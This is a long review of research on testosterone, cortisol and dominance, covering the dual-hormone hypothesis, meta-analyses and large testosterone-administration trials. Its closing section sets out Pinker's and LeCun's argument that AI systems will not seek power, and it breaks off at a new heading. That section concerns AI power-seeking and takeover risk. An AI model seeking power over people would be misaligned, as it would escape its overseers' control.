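Nobody measured these officials' hormones. Mazur and Booth point out that castrated men still produce a little testosterone in their adrenal glands, so the officials' levels would have been very low but not zero. Even so, the officials are strong evidence against the claim that a man needs high testosterone in his blood to seek power and hold it for years, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute it.

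The careers of powerful eunuchs are much weaker evidence on whether testosterone increases ambition on average. Historians remember the few eunuchs who ruled, not the thousands who swept floors and carried messages. Rulers also had a reason to promote eunuchs, who could not father heirs to start a rival dynasty, so their success partly reflects unusual opportunities. That does not explain the rise of Agha Mohammad Khan. A rival of his family castrated him as a boy, but he fought his way to the throne of Iran and founded the Qajar dynasty in the late eighteenth century.

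The age at castration also limits what each case can show. Wei was castrated as an adult, reportedly a gambler in debt who chose the operation to enter palace service. His brain had developed with normal testosterone before birth and during puberty, and he may already have been ambitious. Basil and Agha Mohammad Khan are more informative because they lost their testes before puberty, so their ambition cannot have depended on the surge of testosterone that normally comes with it. But they had working testes in the womb, so their careers cannot show whether a man would seek power if his brain had developed without testosterone from the start.

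## The dual-hormone hypothesis

In *Testosterone and cortisol jointly regulate dominance* (2010), the psychologists Pranjal Mehta and Robert Josephs proposed that testosterone goes with dominance only in people with low cortisol. They called this the dual-hormone hypothesis. It could explain why the correlations between testosterone and dominance in people are weak. A study that ignored cortisol would mix these people with others in whom testosterone makes no difference, and would find a weak relation or none. The correlations may instead be weak because testosterone has little effect on dominance.

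### The 2010 studies

The first of their two studies included both men and women. One participant, the leader, stood behind another and told them how to arrange blocks to match a pattern, and later the two swapped roles. Seven observers watched videos of the task and rated each leader on 19 items, such as whether the person seemed confident and assertive and gave clear instructions. These items measure self-assurance more than intimidation. Leaders with more testosterone got higher ratings if their cortisol was low, but testosterone and the ratings were unrelated among leaders with high cortisol.

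In the second study, men competed against an opponent and then chose whether to challenge him again. Men with more testosterone were more likely to want a rematch if their cortisol was low, but less likely if it was high. This pattern was strongest in men who had just lost.

The University of Texas at Austin's press release, *Stress Hormone Blocks Testosterone’s Effects, Study Shows* (2010), presents this as cause and effect. But both studies only measured the hormones in saliva, so neither could show that cortisol blocked testosterone's effects.

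### Why cortisol might block testosterone

Mehta (2014) gives a psychological reason to expect the pattern. High cortisol goes with stress and inhibited behaviour, and low cortisol with relaxation and a readiness to approach things. A man with high testosterone and low cortisol might therefore want status and feel free to compete for it, whereas a man with high testosterone and high cortisol might want it just as much but avoid a contest he could lose.

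Stress hormones suppress the reproductive chain at every level, from the hypothalamus to the testes, but this alone cannot explain the pattern, because the testosterone level that researchers measure already reflects the suppression. If two men with equal testosterone behave differently because of their cortisol, cortisol must interfere at a later step, perhaps in the cells that respond to testosterone. Researchers cannot tell from saliva samples whether that happens.

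There are also physiological reasons to expect the opposite. *Testosterone, Cortisol, and Status-Striving Personality Features* (Grebe, Del Giudice and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which male juncos given testosterone had higher levels of the stress hormone corticosterone, and those levels rose more under stress. Stress hormones release stored energy, which a male needs if testosterone makes him sing more and range further. If the same is true of people, high cortisol could strengthen the effects of testosterone.

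### What an interaction is

Researchers test the hypothesis with an equation:

dominance = b0 + b1·T + b2·C + b3·T·C

T and C are a person's testosterone and cortisol in standard units, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Dominance is in standard units too. The last term is the interaction. If we collect the terms that contain T, we get the slope of testosterone, which is the change in predicted dominance when testosterone rises by one standard deviation:

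slope of T = b1 + b3·C

If b3 is zero, the slope is the same for everyone. The dual-hormone hypothesis predicts that b3 is negative, so the slope decreases as cortisol rises.

Suppose that b1 is 0.15 and b3 is −0.15. For people with low cortisol, conventionally one standard deviation below the mean, the slope is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. For people with high cortisol, one standard deviation above the mean, it is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. Statisticians call these values simple slopes. At two standard deviations above the mean, the slope is −0.15, so the same equation can produce both a blocked relation, as in the first 2010 study, and a reversed one, as in the second.

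The equation also shows how cortisol could hide a real relation. If b1 is 0 and b3 is still −0.15, the slope is 0.15 at low cortisol and −0.15 at high cortisol. If the two hormones vary independently, a researcher who measures only testosterone will then find no relation.

A negative b3 could mean either that cortisol changes the effect of testosterone or that testosterone changes the effect of cortisol, because the slope of cortisol is b2 + b3·T. The hypothesis requires b3 itself to differ from zero. A significant testosterone slope at low cortisol and a non-significant one at high cortisol are not enough, because two nearly equal slopes can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

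### The average of 33 studies

*A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis* (Dekkers, Agelink and colleagues, 2019) combined 49 results from 33 studies with 8,538 participants, covering status, dominance, risk-taking, aggression and psychopathy. The average interaction was in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but very small (r = −0.061, p = 0.026), accounting for less than 0.4% of the variation in these outcomes. It corresponds to a b3 of about −0.06 in the equation. If b1 were 0.06, the slope of testosterone would be 0.12 at low cortisol and zero at high cortisol.

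An effect this small takes a very large sample to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the standard formula gives:

n ≈ (2.80 / 0.061)² + 3 ≈ 2,100

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the cut-off for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to pass it four times out of five. The 33 studies averaged about 260 participants. A study of that size would detect the effect only about one time in six.

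Dekkers and colleagues found signs of publication bias and signs that flexible analysis had made some results look more significant than they were. The true average may therefore be closer to zero than −0.061.

This hypothesis allows a lot of flexibility in analysis. Researchers can use the baseline level of each hormone or its change during a task, and can analyse men and women together or separately. They must also decide which behaviour counts as seeking status. Grebe and colleagues give an example from the Ultimatum Game, the bargaining game that the Japanese rugby players played. In one study, players with high baseline testosterone and falling cortisol were more likely to reject unfair offers. In another, players with rising testosterone and falling cortisol were more likely to accept them. Both results could be counted as support for the hypothesis, although the behaviours are opposites.

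### Opening the file drawer

Grebe and colleagues also examined the published tests of the interaction and then added unpublished results of their own. Of the 55 published tests they found, about 20 were significant in the predicted direction. They then used a method called p-curve, which examines how far below 0.05 the significant p-values fall. If the effect were real and the studies had even a 30% chance of detecting it, 43% of the significant p-values should be below 0.01. The significant p-values in this literature were spread fairly evenly. The team estimated that the studies had a 16% chance of detecting a real interaction (90% confidence interval 5% to 44%), which is close to the one in six calculated above from the meta-analysis.

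The new data came from seven samples with 718 people in total, which the researchers had collected for other purposes. Participants had given saliva and answered questions about traits such as how forceful they were, whether they stood up to rivals and how much they enjoyed risk. The average interaction was about 0.02, slightly against the hypothesis. No trait showed a significant interaction. The strongest hint of one was for dominance in men (0.28), in the same direction, but only the 40 rugby players in one sample had answered that questionnaire.

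These results are stronger evidence against a large interaction than against a tiny one, because 718 people are far fewer than 2,100. The team thought it was too early to reject the hypothesis and called for precise predictions and large preregistered studies.

Some published studies had already found the reverse pattern. In a 2013 experiment by Denson and colleagues, women each gave a speech, which another woman then insulted. They then competed against her and could punish her with blasts of noise. Testosterone was more strongly related to their aggression when cortisol was high. In 2017 Efrat Barel and colleagues found the same reversal for self-reported risk-taking.

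### The defenders' replies

Supporters of the hypothesis have several explanations for this record. In a 2020 review, Erik Knight and colleagues suggested that researchers should look at attained status rather than competitive behaviour. In the meta-analysis, the interaction seemed largest for direct measures of status, though not significantly so. Sherman, Lerner and colleagues, in *The Interaction of Testosterone and Cortisol Is Associated with Attained Status*, also report an interaction in male executives, whose status they measured by the number of subordinates. In a study of college athletes, teammates gave higher status to women with high testosterone and low cortisol. This explanation yields the new prediction that a study measuring both rank and behaviour should find a stronger interaction for rank.

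Another reply is that the interaction appears only in some situations, which can also produce a definite prediction. *The causal effect of testosterone on men's competitive behavior* (2022) reports an experiment in which men received testosterone before a maths competition.

The researchers predicted that testosterone would make men with low baseline cortisol prefer high-status opponents to low-status ones, and they report evidence that cortisol and the opponent's status both mattered. Because they changed testosterone themselves, the behaviour cannot have caused the difference in testosterone. They measured cortisol but did not change it, so something else associated with low cortisol could explain its apparent effect.

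Without a prediction of this kind, researchers can explain away any result that contradicts the hypothesis by appealing to context. If they find no interaction, they can check whether one appears only in losers, or only in people with a certain personality. If they check enough of these conditions, one will probably seem to matter by chance.

Defenders also object that questionnaires are a poor test, because hormones may affect behaviour without changing how people see themselves. If so, the interactions should be stronger for observed behaviour than for self-reports. Neither 2019 paper found a significant difference between the two kinds of measure, although the comparison of p-values had little power. In one of the seven samples, romantic partners also rated the participants, and the interactions for these ratings were also close to zero.

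One or two saliva samples may also be too crude a measure of a person's hormones. Hair accumulates hormones over a longer period, and a 2018 study of adolescents that used hair samples did find the predicted interaction for aggressive behaviour. If poor measurement is the problem, other studies using hair should find the interaction too.

### Hyraxes and gorillas

Rock hyraxes are small mammals that live in groups of several females and usually one adult male. In *The interaction between cortisol and testosterone predicts leadership*, Goll, Bordes and colleagues (2023) measured hormones in the hair of wild hyraxes from five groups. They counted an animal as a leader if it was the first to reach a feeding site, leave the den in the morning or approach a loudspeaker playing a pup's screams. Going first is risky because predators may be waiting.

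The interaction was negative and significant in nearly all the analyses. Hyraxes with more testosterone were more likely to lead if their cortisol was low and less likely to lead if it was high. This is the clearest recent support for the hypothesis, but each analysis relied on repeated observations of only 6 to 25 animals. The typical leader also had low testosterone in most situations. Leading also meant taking the risk of arriving first at a bush, which is different from having priority over other hyraxes.

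Mountain gorillas compete more openly. In *Examining the dual hormone hypothesis in wild male mountain gorillas*, Grebe, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) observed 30 adult males in Rwanda for 2,149 hours and measured the breakdown products of androgens and stress hormones in their dung. Males with higher androgen levels directed more aggression at other adult males, but stress hormones did not alter this relation. The interaction between androgens and stress hormones did not predict displays, threats or physical attacks.

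If Knight's suggestion about attained status were right, top-ranking male gorillas should have had high androgens relative to their stress hormones. But third-ranking males had the highest relative level, significantly above the top two ranks. This is only indirect evidence about the interaction, because the researchers subtracted one standardised hormone level from the other. A male high in both hormones would therefore get the same score as a male low in both, although the hypothesis distinguishes between them. Top-ranking males also competed with other males the least, so in this species high rank is a poor sign that a male is still striving for it.

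### Recent and preregistered tests in people

Recent human studies have mostly found no interaction between testosterone and cortisol. PsyPost's *Testosterone boosts dominance as individuals climb the social ladder, study finds* reports that the Japanese rugby study found no evidence of one. In the month-long study of male students, Catena and colleagues found that cortisol did not change how testosterone related to sexual desire or courtship.

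Barel's 2017 study had found the reverse pattern. In *Gonadal hormones and impulsivity facets*, Barel, Cohen and Mahagna (2026) tested the interaction again in 197 students, measuring four kinds of impulsivity, including seeking exciting experiences. The coefficient for the interaction between testosterone and cortisol was between −0.02 and 0.02 for all four. Cortisol interacted with oestradiol for two of them, lack of forethought and lack of perseverance. PsyPost's *The testosterone myth* reports that a 2026 meta-analysis on risk-taking more generally found too few suitable studies to judge the hypothesis.

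Some researchers now apply the hypothesis to outcomes that have little to do with dominance. Donovan and Corpuz (2025), in *The dual-hormone hypothesis and first-time fathers’ relationship satisfaction at 3 months postpartum*, predicted that among 220 new fathers, those with high testosterone and low cortisol would be the least satisfied with their relationships. These men were instead the most satisfied, though the interaction was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Donovan and Corpuz acknowledged that this was the opposite of their prediction, but still described it as evidence that the hypothesis applies to relationships. If results in either direction count as support, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything about relationships.

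In *The role of subjective distress in contextualizing testosterone-cortisol coupling* (2026), McAfee, Josephs and colleagues had participants inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, which causes breathlessness and a racing heart, and a few days later give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. Among the 115 men, high testosterone with low cortisol in the first session predicted more stress in the second, but only in men who had found the first at least as distressing as average. The researchers, who include one of the hypothesis's two originators, say they use its name for this hormonal pattern and not for a direct test of dominance, so their result cannot confirm the original claim.

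Shields, Brandes and colleagues (2021) preregistered a test of the hypothesis in adolescents, using several measures of both hormones and of dominance. The results, reported in *Do Testosterone and Cortisol Jointly Relate to Adolescent Dominance*, were largely null.

Sundin, Chopik and colleagues, including Mehta and Knight, ran a much larger preregistered test on broader traits. *Estimating the Associations between Big Five Personality Traits, Testosterone, and Cortisol* pooled 25 samples with 3,964 people, about 3,500 of whom had cortisol measurements. The interaction between testosterone and cortisol did not significantly predict any of the five traits. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size in the meta-analysis, so low power probably does not explain the result. A better objection is that these traits are only loosely related to dominance. Extraversion, for instance,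 combines assertiveness with sociability. Many of the samples also used very short questionnaires. No preregistered study of dominance itself seems to have come close to the 2,100 people needed.

The largest experiment to examine cortisol's role did so only as a side question. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection* describes a preregistered trial in which 1,000 men received a single nasal dose of testosterone or a placebo, then took a test of whether they reason carefully or trust their first intuition. According to PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn’t make men overconfident*, an exploratory analysis found suggestive evidence that testosterone's effect on test scores was more positive in men with higher baseline cortisol. The test measured reasoning, so even a firm result would not show whether cortisol blocks testosterone's effect on dominance.

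## What happens when people are given testosterone

Researchers test whether testosterone makes people more competitive by giving some volunteers the hormone and others a placebo. They assign volunteers at random, so the groups should be similar on average in age, health and past success, and these factors cannot easily explain a later difference in behaviour.

### Doses, waiting times and blinding

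In the studies that *A Systematic Review of the Role of Oxytocin, Cortisol, and Testosterone* lists, men typically rub a gel containing 100 or 150 milligrams of testosterone into their skin. Most of the testosterone never reaches the blood. The men start the tasks between 50 minutes and four hours later. Women typically hold 0.5 milligrams of testosterone under the tongue and wait about four hours before starting.

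Recent trials in men use a nasal gel, which works faster. Geniole, Procyshyn and colleagues (2019) measured how fast in *Using a Psychopharmacogenetic Approach To Identify the Pathways*. They gave 13 men 11 milligrams of testosterone on one day and a placebo on another, and took blood five times each day. Testosterone rose sharply within 15 minutes and was still above the placebo level after three hours. Later experiments therefore begin about half an hour after the dose, which raises a man's blood testosterone by 60 to 80%.

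Women are given much larger doses than men relative to their normal levels. Geniole and colleagues noted in a 2020 meta-analysis that the usual dose under the tongue raises a woman's testosterone about 2,000% above her baseline, compared with 50 to 100% in recent studies of men. Differences between the results of studies in women and men could therefore be due to dose rather than sex.

Most of these experiments are double-blind, so neither the volunteers nor the staff who deal with them know who received the hormone. This matters because men who think they have taken testosterone may act the way they believe it makes men act. In a 1994 Finnish trial of 27 men, the placebo group reported more irritability and anger than either the testosterone group or a separate control group. In the 2019 nasal gel study, participants did no better than chance at guessing which gel they had received.

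### The small experiments

Around 2009, researchers began to combine these methods with games that economists use to measure generosity, trust and appetite for risk. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. Testosterone made men offer less in one experiment with the Ultimatum Game, which the Japanese rugby players also played, and made women offer more in another.

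Other studies used the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. Women on testosterone sent less but returned a larger share. In a simulated stock market, men on testosterone put more money into volatile shares.

The studies that found any statistically significant effect on these economic measures had between 24 and 118 participants. In 2017, a larger experiment by Gideon Nave and colleagues gave 243 men testosterone or a placebo, then a test of cognitive reflection, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, many people answer that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Men on testosterone got fewer of these questions right, which suggested that the hormone makes men trust their first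 intuition.

### Why small samples mislead

The share of significant results that are true depends on the significance threshold, on how many of the tested hypotheses were true, and on the studies' power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. A threshold of 5% therefore does not mean that 95% of significant results are true.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, with 20% power. They detect 20 of the 100 true effects. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 5%, or 45, also produce a significant result by chance. The share of positive results that are true is then:

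20 / (20 + 45) ≈ 31%

With 80% power, the share rises to 80 / 125, or 64%. If the researchers also lower the threshold from 5% to 0.5%, only 4.5 false hypotheses pass on average, and about 95% of positive results are true.

Nobody knows what share of hypotheses about testosterone are true, but 20% power is realistic for small studies. An experiment that splits 40 people into two equal groups has about that much power to detect an effect of d = 0.35. As with small correlational studies, only a large result can be significant. In this experiment it would have to be about d = 0.64 or more, which is nearly twice the true effect.

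Hormone experiments are also expensive, so researchers usually measure several outcomes and look for effects in subgroups, which makes chance findings more likely. Dreber and colleagues point out that few of the early studies had a detailed preregistered plan to limit these choices.

### A thousand men

To avoid these problems, Dreber and colleagues ran a trial with 1,000 men aged 18 to 45, recruited at three sites in Ontario between February 2018 and December 2023. Half received 11 milligrams of testosterone in a nasal gel and half received a placebo. After 30 minutes, all the men made decisions for real money at separate computers. The team included Pranjal Mehta, who co-proposed the dual-hormone hypothesis, and Justin Carré, whose laboratory had reported effects of testosterone on aggression.

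The researchers published their analysis plans after data collection had started but before anyone had examined the data. They called a result significant only if p was below 0.005, and suggestive if it was between 0.005 and 0.05. With 500 men in each group, the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting was:

d ≈ (2.81 + 0.84) × √(2 / 500) ≈ 0.23

Here 2.81 replaces the usual cut-off of 1.96, 0.84 is the usual margin for 80% power, and the square root is the standard error of d.

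They based the direction of their nine main predictions on earlier positive findings. The table gives the difference between the testosterone and placebo groups for each prediction. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give another.

| Outcome | Predicted effect | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer in the Ultimatum Game ($0 to $10) | Higher | 0.055 | −0.085 to 0.194 |
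| Share of unfair offers rejected | Higher | 0.015 | −0.026 to 0.056 |
| Money sent in the trust game ($0 to $10) | Lower | 0.078 | −0.235 to 0.392 |
| Share returned in the trust game | Higher | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Gift in the dictator game ($0 to $10) | Lower | −0.037 | −0.296 to 0.223 |
| Share choosing to compete | Higher | 0.019 | −0.041 to 0.079 |
| Risk score (higher means less risk-averse) | Higher | 0.019 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
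| Loss aversion | Lower | 0.032 | −0.096 to 0.159 |
| Insensitivity to the cost of giving to charity | Higher | −1.9 | −6.9 to 3.1 |

None of the nine estimates was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.21. For the first eight outcomes, the researchers calculated that their data were strong evidence against any predicted effect larger than about d = 0.15 to 0.26, depending on the task. A smaller effect could still exist, but the earlier experiments had far too few participants to detect it reliably.

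Willingness to compete was the measure closest to a wish to win. Each man chose between a fixed payment per unit of work and a tournament payment that depended on beating others. The share choosing the tournament was 1.9 percentage points higher among men given testosterone, with an interval from −4.1 to 7.9, which is compatible with either a modest increase or a decrease.

The team also tested whether testosterone affects only some men. Its effect on willingness to compete was no stronger in men who scored high on dominance. Baseline cortisol did not change its effect on competing, risk-taking, giving or rejecting unfair offers. Men's natural testosterone levels did not change its effect either, though the team had not preregistered that test.

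*Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete* (2024) reports two earlier experiments with similar results. Teams in Europe and the United States designed them independently, with 91 and 242 men, and tested the men about 4 hours or 21 to 24 hours after the dose. Testosterone's effects on willingness to compete, confidence and risk-taking were all weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

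### Reflection and confidence

Later studies also did not consistently reproduce the 2017 result on cognitive reflection. Scientists who had published conflicting findings then designed a trial together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection*, by Knight, Nave and colleagues (2026), reports that trial of 1,000 men. The men answered seven reworded questions and earned a dollar for each correct answer.

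According to PsyPost, the men on testosterone answered an average of 3.01 questions correctly, compared with 2.86 for the men on placebo. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the 2017 result.

The researchers had also predicted that testosterone would make men overconfident. Instead, men on testosterone gave significantly lower estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly than men on placebo did. Nave told PsyPost that other researchers should replicate this result before anyone draws strong conclusions from it. The men had also guessed how well the average participant did, and testosterone did not significantly change how far above that average they placed themselves, so the result does not show that the hormone made them feel inferior to others.

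The 2025 and 2026 papers probably describe the same 1,000 men. The dose, age range and group sizes match, and 13 of the 15 researchers on each paper worked on both. If so, the papers report two sets of measurements from one very large experiment, and any peculiarity of that sample would affect both.

### Risk-taking

Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues (2026), in *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion*, combined 94 results from 52 studies with 17,340 people. The average correlation between testosterone and risk-taking was almost zero (−0.002, 95% confidence interval −0.043 to 0.039).

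Only seven of the 94 results came from experiments that gave people testosterone. Another 51 came from the ratio of index finger length to ring finger length, which some researchers use as a sign of testosterone exposure before birth. Large studies have cast doubt on that measure, so a zero correlation with it could simply mean that the measure is bad. But when the team repeated the analysis using only blood tests, saliva tests and the experiments that gave people testosterone, the overall result was essentially the same.

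The meta-analysis covers studies found up to March 2023, before the thousand-man trial appeared, so the trial is separate evidence for the same conclusion. The meta-analysis did find a positive correlation of 0.09 in tasks where people choose between lotteries. This is weak evidence of an effect, because a test for differences between task types was far from significant (p = 0.92).

Another meta-analysis, *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking* (2025), concluded that testosterone may influence risk-taking but that larger trials were needed to confirm it. Researchers at the University of Basel estimated that around 90% or more of the correlational studies on natural testosterone levels and risk-taking also had samples too small to give them enough statistical power.

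PsyPost's *Testosterone enhances men's sensitivity to the negative outcomes of risky choices* (2023) describes an experiment in which testosterone did not change how often men gambled with money or with hypothetical lives. But after a gamble went badly, men on testosterone were more likely than men on placebo to choose the safe option next. If this result holds up, testosterone makes men more cautious after a loss, which is hard to reconcile with its reputation for making men reckless.

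Researchers can also raise a man's own testosterone with letrozole, a drug that blocks aromatase. In one such experiment, the men took more risks, especially when they did not know the odds. But letrozole also lowers oestradiol, so either change could have been responsible.

### Aggression

Most laboratory studies of aggression cannot let participants hurt one another, so many use a computer game. In the 2019 study by Geniole and Procyshyn's team, a man earned a point, worth 50 cents, by pressing a key 100 times. Now and then a fictitious opponent appeared to steal one of his points. He could take a point back by pressing another key ten times, but he did not get to keep it. Taking points used up his time and earned him nothing, and the researchers counted it as aggression.

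In 2017 Carré's laboratory reported the first results of this kind in *Exogenous Testosterone Rapidly Increases Aggressive Behavior in Dominant and Impulsive Men*. Testosterone had no significant overall effect on aggression in the 114 men, but it increased aggression in those who scored high on dominance or low on self-control.

The 2019 study from the same laboratory tested 308 men. The researchers combined dominance, low self-control and a tendency to see oneself as independent of other people into one personality score. Across all the men, testosterone increased aggression by d = 0.22, just short of significance (p = 0.06). The effect was d = 0.27 in men one standard deviation above the average personality score (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.50) and d = −0.04 in men one standard deviation below it.

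Testosterone had its largest effect, d = 0.51, in high-scoring men who also had a more efficient form of the androgen receptor. On testosterone, these men reported more pleasure in stealing points, but did not report more anger when they lost points. This fits the experiments on mice in which testosterone seems to make fighting more rewarding.

The personality result is plausible but uncertain. The interaction between testosterone and the score was barely significant (p = 0.043), and the researchers had not preregistered the study or corrected for the number of tests. They first checked the score on the 114 men from 2017, but two of its three traits came from those same data, so the check was only partly independent.

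Geniole and colleagues wrote in their 2020 meta-analysis that such effects still needed independent replication in large samples. The later evidence from the thousand-man data is indirect, because neither paper measured aggression. In those data, dominance did not change testosterone's effect on willingness to compete, and personality did not change its effect on reflection.

The 2020 meta-analysis pooled only 14 results, two of them from women, from experiments that gave people testosterone. The average effect on aggression was r = 0.046 (95% confidence interval −0.015 to 0.108), or a d of about 0.09. If the true effect is this small, researchers would need about 3,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

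Individual experiments have had mixed results on aggression. In *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males*, Wagels, Votinov and colleagues (2018) gave 103 men testosterone or a placebo before a competitive game in which they were provoked, and reported that the men given testosterone reacted more strongly. But in *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game*, people given testosterone described themselves as less aggressive and less anxious than people given a placebo.

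### Status without aggression

Some researchers argue that testosterone makes people pursue status by whatever behaviour earns it. Nautilus' *The Unbelievable Strength of the Testosterone Myth* suggests that the hormone might promote kindness where kindness brings status. On this view, measuring aggression and risk-taking would miss the hormone's effect in settings where neither brings status.

Two experiments give this idea some support. In a 2016 experiment with 40 men, those given testosterone punished unfair offers more heavily and rewarded generous ones more. In a 2020 experiment, testosterone made men more likely to donate money when they had an audience. But like the dual-hormone hypothesis, this idea can fit almost any result unless researchers specify in advance which behaviour should earn status.

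Polo, Fajardo and colleagues (2024), in *The role of exogenous testosterone and social environment*, tested 95 young Chilean men, each once after testosterone and once after a placebo. Most came in groups of five who already knew one another, so they had reputations to protect. The researchers predicted that testosterone would make the men more aggressive where dominance could win status and more cooperative where prestige could, but it did neither.

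The men expressed more interest in short-term relationships when a woman was present than when a man was, but testosterone had no detectable effect on this interest. Still, 95 men are too few to rule out a small effect of testosterone on status-seeking.

The charity task in the thousand-man trial also tested status-seeking. People tend to admire generosity more when it costs the giver more, so the researchers predicted that a higher cost would discourage men on testosterone less from donating. They found no such effect, but the men sat at isolated computer stations, where a generous gift had little chance of impressing anyone.

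### Treatment over weeks and months

Single-dose studies can show only the effects of a brief rise in testosterone. Bodybuilders and some patients take the hormone for months, and some of the clearest increases in aggression have followed very large repeated doses. *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* describes a trial in which healthy men received 600 milligrams a week for six weeks, several times what a man's testes produce. The treatment significantly increased manic symptoms and aggressive responses.

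*Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* combines 12 randomised trials with 562 men and finds the overall increase stated in its title, although many of the individual trials had found no effect. In one, 31 men received 200 milligrams a week for up to eight weeks without becoming more irritable or more ready to fight. All this evidence also comes from men's reports of their own feelings, and a man can feel irritable without wanting authority over anyone.

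More moderate treatment seems to have little effect on competition or risk-taking. In a 2024 study, *Effects of testosterone enanthate on aggression, risk-taking, competition, mood*, Lieberman and colleagues gave about 50 healthy young men weekly injections of 200 milligrams of testosterone or a placebo while severely restricting their food for 28 days. Testosterone had no consistent effect on aggression, risk-taking or competition. The food restriction makes the result harder to generalise, since hunger may have made all the men less inclined to compete.

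At least two studies have given women repeated doses of testosterone. One gave 200 menopausal women testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks and found no effect on a range of economic decisions. In another, *Low‐dose testosterone administration and oestrogen synthase availability in the female brain* (Dubol, Jonasson and colleagues, 2026), ten young women applied testosterone gel every day for a week. Their average blood testosterone level rose ninefold, but their aggression scores did not change significantly. With ten women and no placebo group, this pilot study could have missed a moderate effect.

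Doctors prescribe testosterone replacement for men who produce too little of it. *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* reports that replacement did not increase aggression, as rated by the men or their partners. In one placebo-controlled trial, men with low testosterone received 200 milligrams a week for eight weeks. They became no more aggressive or impulsive, and their anger, fatigue and low mood decreased. A man who feels better may well become more active at work, but that would not show that testosterone had made him want power.

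The opposite treatment, androgen deprivation, is common in advanced prostate cancer because testosterone helps these tumours grow. Doctors often use a drug that imitates GnRH but acts continuously instead of in pulses. LH surges briefly, then falls as the pituitary stops responding, and within weeks the testes make almost no testosterone. This treatment is much closer to the castration experiments on animals than a nasal dose is.

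Men on androgen deprivation usually lose much of their sexual desire, and many feel tired or depressed. But most of them are older men with cancer who know what the drug does. If one of them resigns as chairman of a company, the cause could be low testosterone, fatigue or the diagnosis. The main trials of the treatment measure tumours and survival, so they offer little evidence about ambition.

### Replies to the null results

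A short wait between dose and test is unlikely to explain all the null results. Half an hour may be too short, since testosterone's effects through gene activity can take hours, but the paired experiments of 2024 tested men after about 4 or 21 to 24 hours and also found no effect. The usual four-hour wait in studies of women comes from an experiment with eight women, in which the effect was only just significant (p = 0.04). None of these experiments recreates years of high testosterone, however.

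Another objection is that the largest trial included only men, while some of the findings it tried to reproduce came from women. The objection is fair for the results on trust and on offers in the Ultimatum Game. It is a weaker defense of the popular belief about testosterone, because that belief is mostly about men.

The most serious objection is that the tasks were not contests for rank. In the thousand-man trial, participants did not learn their earnings from any task until the experiment was over, so they had no win or loss to react to and no rank to defend. A dose given before a set of private decisions is a poor imitation of the testosterone pulse that a California mouse has after winning a fight at home.

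A better test would give men testosterone or a placebo after a real win or loss among people whose opinion matters to them, then measure whether they try to gain or keep a higher position. It would need hundreds of participants and a prediction published in advance. The 2022 experiment on men entering a maths competition came closer to a real contest than most such studies.

None of these experiments tests organising effects, because the volunteers were already adults. Researchers cannot ethically give extra testosterone to healthy fetuses or children to see whether they grow up wanting power, so they rely on indirect evidence. Dreber and colleagues cite a study in which testosterone in umbilical cord blood at birth did not predict economic preferences later in life. But a sample taken at birth may not reflect testosterone levels earlier in pregnancy, when the hormone has its main effects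 on the developing male body.

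## The argument from testosterone to harmless machines

Pinker (2015) wrote *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* in answer to a question about thinking machines that the website Edge had put to scientists and writers. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He wrote that history has produced some power-mad despots, but only because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". An engineer who builds an intelligent machine does not also build those circuits. Pinker added that people who predict disaster rarely imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

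In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he traced the human wish to dominate rivals and amass resources to natural selection, which is inherently competitive. He argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse a circuit in the primate brain with intelligence itself.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They cited female Asian elephants, which are very intelligent but have no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. They concluded that dominance-seeking correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence, and added that people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

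LeCun has since put less weight on testosterone. In early 2024 he told the journalist Billy Perrigo that evolution gave humans a drive for dominance, or at least influence, because they are a social species with a hierarchy. He said orangutans lack the drive because they are not social and it would be useless to them. In February 2026 he told a conference in India that humans desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He said machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired the desire into them, which people would not do.

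These statements differ in detail, but they fit a single argument with four premises:

1. Human power drives come from evolved, hormone-sensitive machinery.
2. That machinery is separate from intelligence.
3. AI systems lack it, and nobody will build it in.
4. Nothing else would produce a comparable drive.

Therefore AI systems will not seek power.

The conclusion follows from the last two premises alone. The first two are meant to remove the most obvious reason for worry, which is that the most intelligent species we know is also very fond of power. If the drive for power were part of intelligence, any sufficiently intelligent machine would have it, and premise 3 would be false. Biologists and psychologists can test premises 1 and 2 without waiting for better machines, because both are claims about people and other animals.

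### Hormones and the human power drive

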